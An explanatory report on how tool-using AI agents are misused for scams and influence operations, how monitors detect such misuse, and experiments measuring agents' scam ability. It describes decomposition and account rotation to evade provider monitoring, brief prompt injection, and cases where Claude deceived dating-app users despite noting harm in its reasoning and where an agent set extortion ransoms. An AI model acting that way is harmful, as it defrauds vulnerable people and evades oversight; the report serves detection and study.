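# Misuse of tool-using AI agents for fraud and disinformation, and how monitoring behaviour can detect it

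## Tool-using agents, and what a monitor can watch

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop and acts through other software. It can send email, operate a web browser, write and run code, or post on social media. Businesses use agents for programming, research and office work. People who run scams and covert political campaigns use them too, because much of that work is writing to many people, keeping many accounts active and remembering who said what. The companies that serve the models try to detect this misuse, as do the platforms and banks it reaches. Some detection methods examine what a user asks for, while others examine what the agent then does and how its actions fit together across hours, sessions and accounts.

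### How an agent works

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any outside function that the model can call, such as a mailbox or a search engine. To call a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and supplies the details, such as an email's address and message. The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step.

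Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with expense receipts. An employee asks the agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the work, transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system flags a hotel bill that exceeds the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it asks permission to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Once the employee agrees, it reads the policy, changes its plan and continues until it has filed everything or needs the employee again.

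Anthropic lists two components besides the model and the tools: the environment, meaning the files, websites and systems within the agent's reach, and the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. Engineers often use "harness" more broadly. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), from the United Nations University, applies the word to all the software through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and resumes work. Keeping state matters because a language model starts each session with no memory of the last one. A common remedy is a memory file, an ordinary document that the harness loads at the start of every session. The expense agent could save the nightly cap in such a file for the next trip, and a scammer's agent can save a list of victims.

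Every pass through the loop leaves a record. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical run into eight stages, from the user's first prompt through the choice and execution of tools to the final answer. The middle stages can repeat many times. The paper identifies data to log throughout the run, such as the raw prompt, the documents the model retrieved and their sources, and the form and content of each tool's output. The full record of one session, called a trace, contains the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results.

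Tools let a model act as well as produce text. In Anthropic's example, Claude can read the receipt without tools but can't file it. A chatbot can write a begging letter, but a person still has to find an address, send the letter and deal with the reply. An agent with a mailbox can do all of that without anyone reading the letter first. The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes agents as systems that take autonomous actions with effects on the real world. These actions save a campaign labour, but they also give investigators stronger evidence of misuse. A draft of a begging letter might belong to a novel, while a letter sent to four hundred strangers is harder to explain away.

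### Where the harm starts

Harm from an agent can start with its user, with an outsider or with the agent itself. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, a January 2025 safety document for an early web-browsing agent, covers cases where a user asks for a harmful task, a malicious instruction on a website diverts the agent from what its user wanted, or the model makes a mistake that is hard to reverse. Anthropic divides the risk in much the same way, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

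Outsiders usually use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. An email might tell the agent to forward its owner's last ten messages to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might comply. In these attacks, the user is the victim. An agent can also misbehave and cause harm that nobody asked for.

In the fraud and disinformation campaigns considered here, the operator, meaning the person or organisation directing the agent, wants the harmful result, and the agent is working as intended when it delivers it. Many ordinary safeguards therefore do not help. For example, an expense agent's instructions may forbid it to submit a claim without the user's confirmation, which protects an honest employee from the agent's errors. A scammer would confirm the claim, and a scammer who writes the harness can leave the rule out. Training an agent to follow its user's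 wishes more faithfully does not help either, because it makes the agent more useful to whoever directs it, including a scammer.

### Fraud, disinformation and influence operations

Fraud is deception for gain, usually money, at someone else's expense. A scam is a fraud in which the victim takes the decisive step: believing a false story, the victim sends the money or gives away the password. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive. (The same content passed on in good faith is misinformation.)

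An influence operation, by contrast, is a covert effort to shape public opinion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on campaigns the company disrupted, defines it by the intent to deceive or covertly influence people, typically while hiding who started, paid for or coordinated the activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) likewise stresses that the actors conceal their identity or intentions, and neither definition requires them to say anything false.

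The campaign OpenAI describes shows why. Accounts in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Many of the site's articles came from real academic work, some of it under the wrong name. A piece on migration governance, for example, carried the byline of an Australian professor of food science. A fact-checker reading such an article would have been checking a real scholar's work. The deception lay in the byline, the institute and the people behind it, who used the borrowed respectability to promote a "sovereignty index" that made Russia look good.

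A monitor that only tests whether statements are true will miss a good part of the problem, because influence operations also use honest research and real grievances. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre, apparently under Russian control, that hired people in Latin America. As far as OpenAI could tell, they did honest research without knowing whom they were working for. The same campaign also made fake leaked documents, so a single operation can mix true and false material. In an account of Chinese-origin campaigns against American data centres, OpenAI notes that foreign operations have long attached themselves to local issues and sincerely held beliefs.

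### Four places to watch from

In a hypothetical scam, an operator advertises holiday flats it does not own, collects deposits and vanishes. Its AI agents have email, a browser and a memory file, and they run through six accounts with one provider, the company that serves the model.

Someone at the provider who looks at a single request might see a user asking for a friendly reply to a family that wants to rent a flat for a week in August, with a line explaining that €400 will hold the dates. Honest landlords ask for the same thing every day. A check on a single request needs no history, can run before the agent does anything, and will catch an operator who states the purpose outright. However, it cannot establish whether the flat exists or what the same user asked for an hour earlier. Real campaigns include many requests that look ordinary on their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*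 (2026) describes accounts in an influence operation that asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks and format data for worksheets.

An operator can also produce harmless-looking requests on purpose, through decomposition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines this as splitting a harmful goal into a sequence of requests that together achieve it, although no request achieves it alone. In the holiday scam, one request might cover the advertisement, another the reply and another the bookkeeping.

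The session trace connects some of these pieces. It might show the agent opening its memory file, finding eleven flats under four landlords' names, posting the same photographs for two of them, and then accepting deposits from three families for the same flat in the same week. Those deposits are hard to reconcile with honest letting, and no single message would reveal all three. But a trace covers only one session, so if the operator keeps advertising, correspondence and bookkeeping in separate sessions, each trace may look like a letting agency's ordinary office work. A trace may also miss some of what the operator does, since a person or another program can act on the agent's output after the session closes.

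An investigator can connect sessions from the same account. *Magnet* (2026), a paper on misuse spread over many sessions, proposes using the user ID to collect the few relevant fragments of a user's history, each innocuous on its own, into one compact bundle of evidence. In the holiday scam, that bundle would include the advertisements, the excuses about viewings and the deposit ledger. But the operator has six accounts, so a single user ID reveals only part of the scam. To find the rest, the provider needs links between accounts, such as a shared payment card, the same memory file or activity at matching times. Operators try to hide these links. Anthropic reports influence operations that reached Claude through rotated accounts, foreign phone numbers and third-party services that masked their location.

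Linking does not let a provider see what happens on somebody else's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. They may also avoid providers altogether. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes groups in China, Iran and Israel that used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. If an operator runs such a model on its own computers, no provider has traffic to inspect.

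The last place to monitor is the destination, meaning the social platform, app store, listings site or bank where the campaign reaches its targets. A listings site can see the same photographs posted under several names, as well as victims' complaints. A bank can see a new account receive €400 transfers from strangers and then empty. Neither can read the prompts, and the bank has not seen the advertisement. Neither may know that an agent was involved, though this hardly matters for their purposes. Destinations can catch campaigns that no model provider could have noticed, including those that use no AI. But they catch them late, when the campaign is already under way and the first deposits may be gone. Operators can also hide evidence from reviewers, as the makers of a dating-app network that Anthropic investigated did when they concealed features from app-store reviewers.

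The provider and the destination therefore tend to see different parts of a campaign. Anthropic says it may see an influence operation while the operators are still building it, but loses visibility once it goes live. OpenAI faced another gap in the International Burke Institute case. ChatGPT wrote promotional posts, but the articles on the website came from elsewhere, so OpenAI had to follow the links to the public internet to find the institution that the posts served.

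### Inputs and behaviour

Input monitoring means judging what someone asks of the model, usually one request or one conversation at a time. Behaviour monitoring means judging what the agent does, including the patterns in its actions across steps, sessions and accounts. The two overlap, because prompts that arrive in a repeated pattern are themselves behaviour. Anthropic found influence operations that reused files of doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, and others whose custom software sent requests to Claude in fixed batches. An analyst who notices such repetition is studying prompts, but the content of any one prompt may matter less than how often it recurs.

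The same ambiguity appears in Zhang and colleagues' list of warning signs that an application is being misused. The list includes high-risk intent, which a single request can reveal, repeated attempts to get round a refusal, which show up only over a series of requests, and automatic publishing without review, which depends on how the operator has set up the system. A workable rule is to call it input monitoring when the judgement rests on the meaning of a request, and behaviour monitoring when it rests on actions or on a pattern, even if the pattern consists of words.

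Behaviour does not always reveal a covert campaign, either. Legitimate marketing agencies also schedule posts for dozens of accounts and reuse templates. In two of the influence operations in Anthropic's report, an advertising or marketing firm ran the campaign alongside its ordinary commercial business. Monitoring actions provides evidence that the request alone does not, but someone still has to distinguish covert campaigns from legitimate ones that resemble them.

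### Measuring a monitor

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by three choices: which part of the trace it reads, how often it judges, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. Whoever deploys the monitor sets a threshold, and the monitor flags anything that scores at or above it. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people.

Suppose that a provider runs a monitor over 1,000 agent sessions, 50 of which belong to scams, with these invented results:

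| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scam sessions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Legitimate sessions | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that it flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 78, or about 51%. Even with a false-positive rate of only 4%, nearly half the flags in this example are against innocent users, and precision falls further as misuse becomes rarer.

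Unlike these figures, the AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The sessions in the table form 47,500 such pairs (50 times 950). If the scam session scores higher in 42,750 of them, the AUC is 0.90. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The AUC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it can hide differences that matter in use. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on simulated sessions in which a user had decomposed a harmful goal. A monitor that read only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.90, and one that read the whole conversation so far reached 0.96. But when the researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of legitimate sessions, the first caught 78% of the harmful ones and the second caught 96%. A high AUC on one threat is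 also weak evidence that a monitor will detect another. The monitor that read the whole conversation reached only 0.52 on agents that an outsider had hijacked. One language model wrote all the agent messages and tool results used to complete these test sessions, so the exact figures may not carry over to real traffic.

Missed scams are harder to count in real traffic than in a benchmark, where the data comes with correct labels. The provider of a live service can investigate the 78 sessions its monitor flagged and work out the monitor's precision, but to find the ten scams the monitor missed, it would have to search the other 922 sessions. At best it can check a sample, and when misuse is rare, a sample has to be very large to contain any.

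## Documented scams run with AI agents

Most of what the public knows about scams run with AI comes from model providers, which investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and publish some of the cases. Because providers can read the operators' prompts, their reports describe in detail how a scam worked, but they contain little about what victims lost. In most of the published cases, people ran the scam and used a model to translate and write. The largest exception is a network of dating apps on which thousands of AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026.

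### The stages of a scam

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a scam into the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is cold contact through a text message, an advert or a reply on social media. The zing stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction, excitement about easy money or alarm over an unpaid bill. The sting is the demand for money. Scammers also have to choose whom to approach and keep the operation hidden from platforms, banks and victims for long enough to get paid.

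In June 2025, OpenAI exposed a task scam it called "Wrong Number", which used very little automation. In a task scam, victims pay money to reach earnings that don't exist. The operators, who were probably in Cambodia, sent text messages offering high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts. One message reached an OpenAI investigator. The scammers offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, while real sellers of likes charged under $10 for a thousand. They moved anyone who answered to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram, who talked about tasks and bonuses. Some victims saw a running total of their "earnings" or received a small payment to build trust. The scammers then asked for a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, a handling fee, or a cryptocurrency transfer to an unnamed "merchant".

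The operators used ChatGPT mostly for translation. They worked in Chinese and their targets wrote in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole, so the typical account alternated between translating an incoming message into Chinese and translating the answer into the target's language. The model doesn't appear to have produced the routine opening messages on WhatsApp. A person was apparently reading each reply and deciding what to send next, which limits how many victims one worker can handle.

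### A dating network with 4,700 AI personas

A China-based app studio that Anthropic tracks as GTG-15001 used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and then to pose as most of the people users chatted with, while advertising the service as fully human. In the two weeks Anthropic examined, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people.

Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the operation in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. To match that, the studio would have needed about 350 workers a day, each typing one message a minute for eight hours. But each user received an average of at most about 94 messages over the two weeks, fewer than seven a day, so the pace would not have seemed automated to them.

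A user in the United States swiped through a feed in which roughly three in four profiles were Claude personas and the rest were real people, with no way to tell them apart. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which the user refilled with in-app coins they had to buy. In an ordinary romance scam, the scammer must eventually ask for money, and a friend, a bank clerk or a monitor is most likely to catch the scam at that point. This app charged for the conversation itself, so the personas only had to keep it going and didn't need to ask for money.

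The studio instructed its personas never to disclose that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to follow a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Other software in the system invented likes and profile visits, and kept track of any user who seemed to doubt that a match was human.

The real people were gig workers, recruited by invitation. The studio paid them per message, video call and social media follow, and let them cash out above a low threshold. They were mainly used to appear live on camera and to follow users back from real social media accounts, which Claude could not do. A user who had just had a video call with one match had some reason to believe the other matches were real. When no worker was free, the system could play a pre-recorded video instead. The workers wrote little themselves. A weaker model from another company proposed three replies,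 and the worker tapped one. Tapping a reply prevented Claude from sending an automatic one, which suggests that Claude could also answer for the real profiles.

The studio also used that weaker model for other tasks, including scoring faces for attractiveness and moderating photos and voice recordings. A separate image-editing model produced the personas' pictures. Each provider therefore saw only part of the operation. Short flirtatious replies give a provider little evidence of a scam, and retouched portraits give even less. Anthropic had the conversations themselves, though the studio reached Claude through resellers that rotated its accounts.

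The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and no single exchange revealed that customers were being charged or deceived. Claude answered in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. An order never to admit to being a machine is a warning sign, but the maker of an honest roleplay app might give the same order, because its customers know the character is fictional and don't want it to keep stepping out of the story. The studio's advertising led its customers to believe the characters were real people, and Claude had no reason to see that advertising during a chat.

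In a small number of the sampled exchanges, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. These included cases where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

The studio also designed the apps to look different while app store reviewers were examining them, and varied the code of its more than 20 apps so that the stores would not recognise them as one family. The apps could take payments through outside processors, and the studio could hide this during a review. Anthropic passed these details to Apple and Google, told the other AI companies how their models had been used, and banned the accounts.

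Anthropic doesn't say how much users spent or how many of the 25,000 paid anything, so that figure shows how many people the operation reached, not how many it defrauded. Many of them may have lost only the price of a few coins. It is also debatable how far each persona was an agent. Claude chose the words without anyone checking them, but according to Anthropic's account, the studio's other software handled the likes, quotas and video, so the autonomy belonged more to the whole system than to Claude.

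### Finding targets and reaching them

OpenAI's investigators judged that how a scam reaches people plays a significant part in its success, however much AI the scammers use for the rest. In a romance scam OpenAI calls "Date Bait", the operators bought social media adverts aimed at young Indonesian men, with keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". An earlier network looked for American men in their forties in medical professions and replied to their posts about golf. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that scammers who were probably in Nigeria had asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy Latin Americans with adverts, and had it check their draft adverts against a platform's published terms. In each case the model could advise or write, but the scammers relied on an advertising account or a social network to reach people.

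Scammers can choose victims more precisely by using stolen data, and an agent can do more of the work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a member of a Russian-language criminal forum who used data from "stealer" malware, which copies passwords and browsing records from infected computers. The forum member connected Claude to these files through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving a model access to outside data and tools. Claude sorted the websites each victim visited into categories, ranked them by frequency and profiled the victim's habits and interests. An analyst could do this by hand for a few victims, but it would be impractical for thousands.

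The evidence for this case is a demonstration that the actor posted on the forum, which shows that the method works on stolen files. Anthropic does not report that the actor used the profiles to defraud anyone, and the actor had reason to make the tool look good because they were advertising their skills to other criminals.

Scammers can also target people who have already lost money. In "False Witness", another operation that very likely ran from Cambodia, the scammers posed as lawyers who recover money lost to earlier scams. They promoted at least six fake law firms through adverts and social media posts, and fraud victims who were searching for help contacted them.

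### Building trust

Date Bait used both a chatbot and people to win its victims' confidence. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis". The chatbot asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code. There, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside further automation and moved him to a platform with profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients. Once he seemed to trust the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete paid "missions".

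The studio behind GTG-15001 divided the labour in almost the opposite way from Date Bait. Its agents held the long conversations, and its people occasionally supplied proof of being real. One likely reason for the difference is the size of the payments. Date Bait tried to extract increasing sums from each man, which took judgement about how much he had and how far he could be pushed. GTG-15001 sold coins to thousands of people, so losing any one of them mattered little.

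Some scammers use AI to script fake group conversations. In the investment scams that OpenAI disrupted in 2025, a newcomer to a WhatsApp group would quickly see half a dozen accounts discussing trades, one posing as an expert and the rest as investors with varying experience and confidence. Eventually the expert would suggest that the newcomer try investing too. The scammers had translated the entire conversation from Chinese in a single block. Similarly, the operators of Wrong Number had asked for a complete conversation in which several personas discussed their earnings. OpenAI describes people using the model in these cases to write the conversations, not to run the accounts as an agent.

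The False Witness scammers used OpenAI's models to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card, false attorney registration records and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from asking others for help. The same "attorney" sometimes appeared at several firms. In messages to victims, the scammers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes war crimes and has no role in refunds. Their most common request to ChatGPT was again translation, sometimes with an instruction to reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer.

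A service can also sell this kind of help to other scammers. In 2025 Anthropic investigated a Telegram bot that was marketed for romance scams and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered replies for the various stages of a scam, images to improve a profile, and support for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" (emotionally intelligent). The 10,000 figure counts the bot's users, each of whom could have been writing to one target or many. Users still had to relay messages between the bot and their targets themselves, a step the dating studio had eliminated a year later.

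### Taking the money and staying hidden

People generally kept control of the money. In Date Bait, the missions became steadily more expensive: a "VIP card", support for a "chosen girl" in a competition, a hotel deposit. Victims paid by bank transfer or digital wallet. The scammers decided when to make the last and largest demand, which they called the "kill", and justified it with invented charges such as a "verification deposit". ChatGPT prepared daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and the scammers' estimate of how much they could take from him at the end. When a victim had paid all he could, the scammers blocked him on Telegram and marked the case closed.

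The fake lawyers promised to charge nothing until clients got their funds back, then asked for a 15% "service fee" before releasing the money. They also charged for consultations and account activation, took payment in cryptocurrency and asked for a screenshot of each transaction.

Other fraud needs no conversation with a victim. A Spanish-speaking operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to maintain an invitation-only shop that checked stolen credit cards and resold the working ones. The agent helped the operator spread the checks over several validation services and pace them to avoid attention. It worked on the shop's software, and ordinary code could do the checking once the shop was running. A monitor looking for deceptive messages would have found none.

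In 2026 Anthropic found a French-speaking operator developing a similar shop, whose customers could see the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. Anthropic suspects that the operator was an affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The operator had also built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Some of the collective's members also stole their victims' keys to AI services, and one attacker used such a key for about three weeks of further attacks. A provider's records would have shown that activity under a legitimate customer's name.

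The August 2025 report also describes a service selling synthetic identities, which combine real personal details with invented ones. Anthropic says Claude helped build parts of the service and that the service went into operation. However, the report's list of tactics for this case repeats the card shop's list word for word, so it gives almost no evidence of what the identity service did.

Scammers also use models for concealment in smaller ways. Some of the Cambodian operators told ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, after months of online discussion about dashes as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp banned one scam's investment groups, the scammers generated messages that blamed the ban on false reports by a competitor. Victims would have seen this explanation at almost the same time as the ban, which might otherwise have warned them.

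The same operations were careless in other ways. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise work schedules and assign desks and dormitory beds, and some of its operators asked about the criminal penalties for online scams. A Date Bait worker asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Although these requests are not deceptive themselves, they link the deceptive ones to an organisation, and a provider that judged each request separately would lose most of that evidence. OpenAI similarly observed that a group of fake job applicants became more efficient by using AI at every step, but also exposed every step to investigators.

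### How much the agents did alone

The cases differ most in how much the model did without human review. In the simplest cases, the model is a writing aid, and a person asks for a message, reads it and sends it. In an automated workflow, software calls the model repeatedly to perform set tasks, while people design the process and use the results. In an autonomous conversation, the model replies to the victim without anyone reading the reply first.

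| Level | Case | What the model did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing aid | Wrong Number, 2025 | Translated, wrote recruitment messages | Ran each conversation, demanded payment |
| Writing aid | Romance-scam bot, 2025 | Suggested replies, made images | Found victims, relayed messages |
| Writing aid | False Witness, 2026 | Translated, forged credentials | Played the lawyers, collected fees |
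| Automated workflow | Stolen-data profiles, 2025 | Sorted browsing records, ranked interests | Supplied the data, chose what to do with it |
| Automated workflow | Fake job applicants, 2025 | Produced tailored résumés in bulk | Applied, sat interviews, handled laptops |
| Autonomous conversation, first stage only | Date Bait, 2026 | Greeted men and directed them to Telegram | Built trust with ChatGPT's help, took the money |
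| Autonomous conversation | GTG-15001, 2026 | Ran thousands of romantic conversations | Made video calls, followed users, ran the business |

The fake applicants behaved in ways consistent with North Korean schemes to place workers in foreign technology jobs. Their scripts looped through job descriptions and produced a matching work history, with references, for each. People still did the interviews, using ChatGPT for answers in real time. The group also wrote messages to recruit people in the United States to receive company laptops. In a related operation, Anthropic found that the workers apparently could not do basic technical tasks without AI and were in effect passing the work they were paid for to Claude.

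The table is not enough evidence to conclude that scammers moved from using AI as a writing aid in 2025 to using autonomous agents in 2026. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, and False Witness was still mainly a translation job that year. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that most of the scams it had disrupted were adding AI to existing methods, and that most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks such as translation. OpenAI's findings are a better guide to typical scams, though they are more than a year old and cover only one company's models.

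The providers' cases also leave out scams run on open models. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) reports a simulation in which open models of moderate size cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90%, while the safeguards of the leading commercial models held. GTG-15001 is a reason for caution about those safeguards. Claude kept that scam going for two weeks because the studio had presented it as a companion app.

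Criminal cases fill part of the gap because they document losses. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse three men of taking about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026. The men and others allegedly contacted junior employees, used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice or image, and asked for help with a confidential transaction. One British technology company allegedly lost $11.5 million. *Romance Scammers Stole $9M From Elderly to Buy Jewels, Lamborghini* (Money Talks News, October 2026) describes guilty pleas by three people in a $9 million dating-app fraud that used AI-driven video and reached victims in 25 states, Germany and Austria.

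These sums are far larger than any the providers have documented, but the AI in both cases produced faces or voices, and neither account describes an agent choosing victims or conducting the fraud. The cases with the best evidence of autonomy have almost no evidence about money.

OpenAI says the Date Bait scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but that its main source was the scammers' own inputs, which it could not verify. False Witness has some outside confirmation, since the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings. For Wrong Number, OpenAI found people demanding refunds, but also genuine users defending the supposed employers.

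### What the large estimates rest on

INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) states that AI-enabled schemes "are estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable" than other fraud. In its press release, INTERPOL (2026) dropped the word "estimated" and gave the figure as a fact.

INTERPOL took the figure from its only source, a January 2026 blog post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Chainalysis checked whether the wallets of scammers it already knew about had sent money to sellers of AI tools, as Investment Executive explains. Operations with such payments took in $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for those without, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. The ratio is about 4.5.

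Scams that used AI earned 4.5 times as much revenue, but this doesn't show that they were more profitable, because they may also have spent more on staff, adverts and software. A larger problem with the comparison is that nobody assigned the AI tools at random. Big, well-organised gangs can afford more of everything, including AI, and would probably have earned more than other gangs even without it.

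Other numbers from the same analysis make this explanation hard to dismiss. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that the AI-linked operations generated 35.1 transfers a day and the others 3.89, a ratio of about nine. If both groups were active for equally long, the AI-linked operations earned only about half as much per transfer. These figures fit equally well with larger operations doing more business and with The Next Web's interpretation that the same operation reaches more people and persuades more of them with AI. They don't directly measure how many people were persuaded.

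The comparison group also includes scammers who use AI. A scammer who pays for ChatGPT with a bank card, or runs a free model at home, leaves no payment to an AI vendor on the blockchain and so counts as a traditional operator. This error could hide part of a real benefit from AI, while the difference in size between gangs could exaggerate it, and the published averages aren't enough to determine which effect is stronger. The figure also isn't about agents. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* lists face-swap software and deepfakes among the tools, along with language models. The finding is only that, among cryptocurrency scams known to one company, those that bought AI tools with cryptocurrency took more money.

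INTERPOL also writes that AI agents can now "autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes". It cites Anthropic's August 2025 report as an example, and its description closely matches one case in that report, from reconnaissance and password theft to "visually alarming" ransom notes. In that case, a criminal used Claude Code to break into networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code selected which data to take, analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000.

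This is strong evidence that an agent can carry a crime through many steps, but the crime was hacking followed by extortion. Nobody had to win the victims' trust, and the victims knew they were under threat. The operator had also written standing instructions, with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. INTERPOL's own definition of fraud requires deceptive actions against the victim, and people still carry out important stages of the documented scams that fit it.

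The $442 billion that INTERPOL cites for worldwide fraud losses in 2025 is an estimate by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, from a report made with a fraud-prevention vendor. It covers all kinds of fraud and does not separate out losses involving AI. Reported fraud losses in the United States rose fourfold, from nearly $4 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024, before web-browsing agents were widely on sale.

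Security companies' surveys that count "attacks by AI agents" are even weaker evidence. Respondents have usually seen an email or heard a voice, and can't tell from that whether an agent, a script or a worker with a chatbot produced it. The companies also sell protection against the attacks they count. Even the broad business survey that INTERPOL cites, in which 77% of leaders reported a rise in fraud, measures their impression of fraud and doesn't show how the fraud was carried out.

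OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, with millions of these checks a month. But OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises, and scammers try to make their use look ordinary. The ratio also doesn't reflect the difference in effect, since one generated text can go to thousands of phones while checking a suspicious text protects one person.

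INTERPOL found scam centres spreading from Southeast Asia to the Middle East, West Africa and Central America. Hundreds of thousands of people work in them. Criminals lured many of these workers with false job offers and then forced them to commit fraud. By late 2025 the trafficked workers came from nearly 80 countries, up from 66 early that year. This growth suggests that AI agents have not yet taken over the work, but captive labour is cheap, so the centres could keep growing for some time even where an agent could do the job.

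## How well agents deceive and persuade people in experiments

Cases published by providers show how scammers use agents, but not how well a human scammer would have done in the same chats. Experiments can compare the two. Researchers have measured, mostly in separate studies, how well agents carry out the steps of a scam, win a person's trust, and change a person's opinion. An agent can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, it might be able to empty a bank account in three minutes but be useless to a scammer because it can't keep the victim on the phone.

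### Carrying out the steps

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, connected a voice version of GPT-4o to a web browser and had it attempt five phone scams, five times each. A researcher played a credulous victim who gave up passwords when asked, and the agent carried out the scams on real websites. In the bank scam, it logged in to Bank of America, asked the victim for the one-time code, found the transfer page, chose a recipient and sent the money. This took 26 actions and about three minutes, and the researchers confirmed that the money had moved.

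The agents completed the bank transfer in one of five attempts and stole a Gmail login in three of five. They succeeded in 36% of all 25 attempts, and a successful scam cost less than $0.75 on average in model fees. Many failures came from misheard passwords and usernames. Fang and colleagues deliberately did not test persuasion, so 36% is the success rate with a victim who believes everything.

Badhe (2025), in *ScamAgents*, tested longer conversations, in text, with a simple script in the victim's place. The script played a compliant, sceptical or cautious person. Each scam had four sub-goals. In the lottery scam, for example, the agent had to announce the prize, make it sound official, ask for personal details and ask for a fee. A run was a full success if the agent completed all four and the model neither refused nor lost the thread. These are the results, averaged over five kinds of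 scam:

| Model | Full success | Range across scams | Failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 69% | 62–74% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 54–64% | 26% |
| Claude 3.7 | 49% | 43–52% | 35% |

The remaining runs were partial successes. Since a refusal ruled out full success, the ranking reflects both skill and willingness to comply, and Llama may have come first mainly because it refused less. The exact percentages deserve little weight because Badhe reports 20 runs for each model and scam, which should make every rate a multiple of 5%, but most are not.

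Five people also rated transcripts of the agent's conversations and of real scam calls on a five-point scale. The real calls scored slightly higher for persuasiveness, 3.9 against 3.6. But the raters, unlike the targets of a scam, had nothing to lose by finding a conversation persuasive.

Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the completion rates are out of date. The use of simulated victims is a more lasting problem, because a simulated victim can be scripted to ask for proof but doesn't get bored, ring a relative or notice that the caller sounds odd. The two studies do establish that models available in 2024 and early 2025 could already do much of the mechanical work of a scam.

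### Winning trust over a week

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an intimate friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds, mainly in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. Another 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

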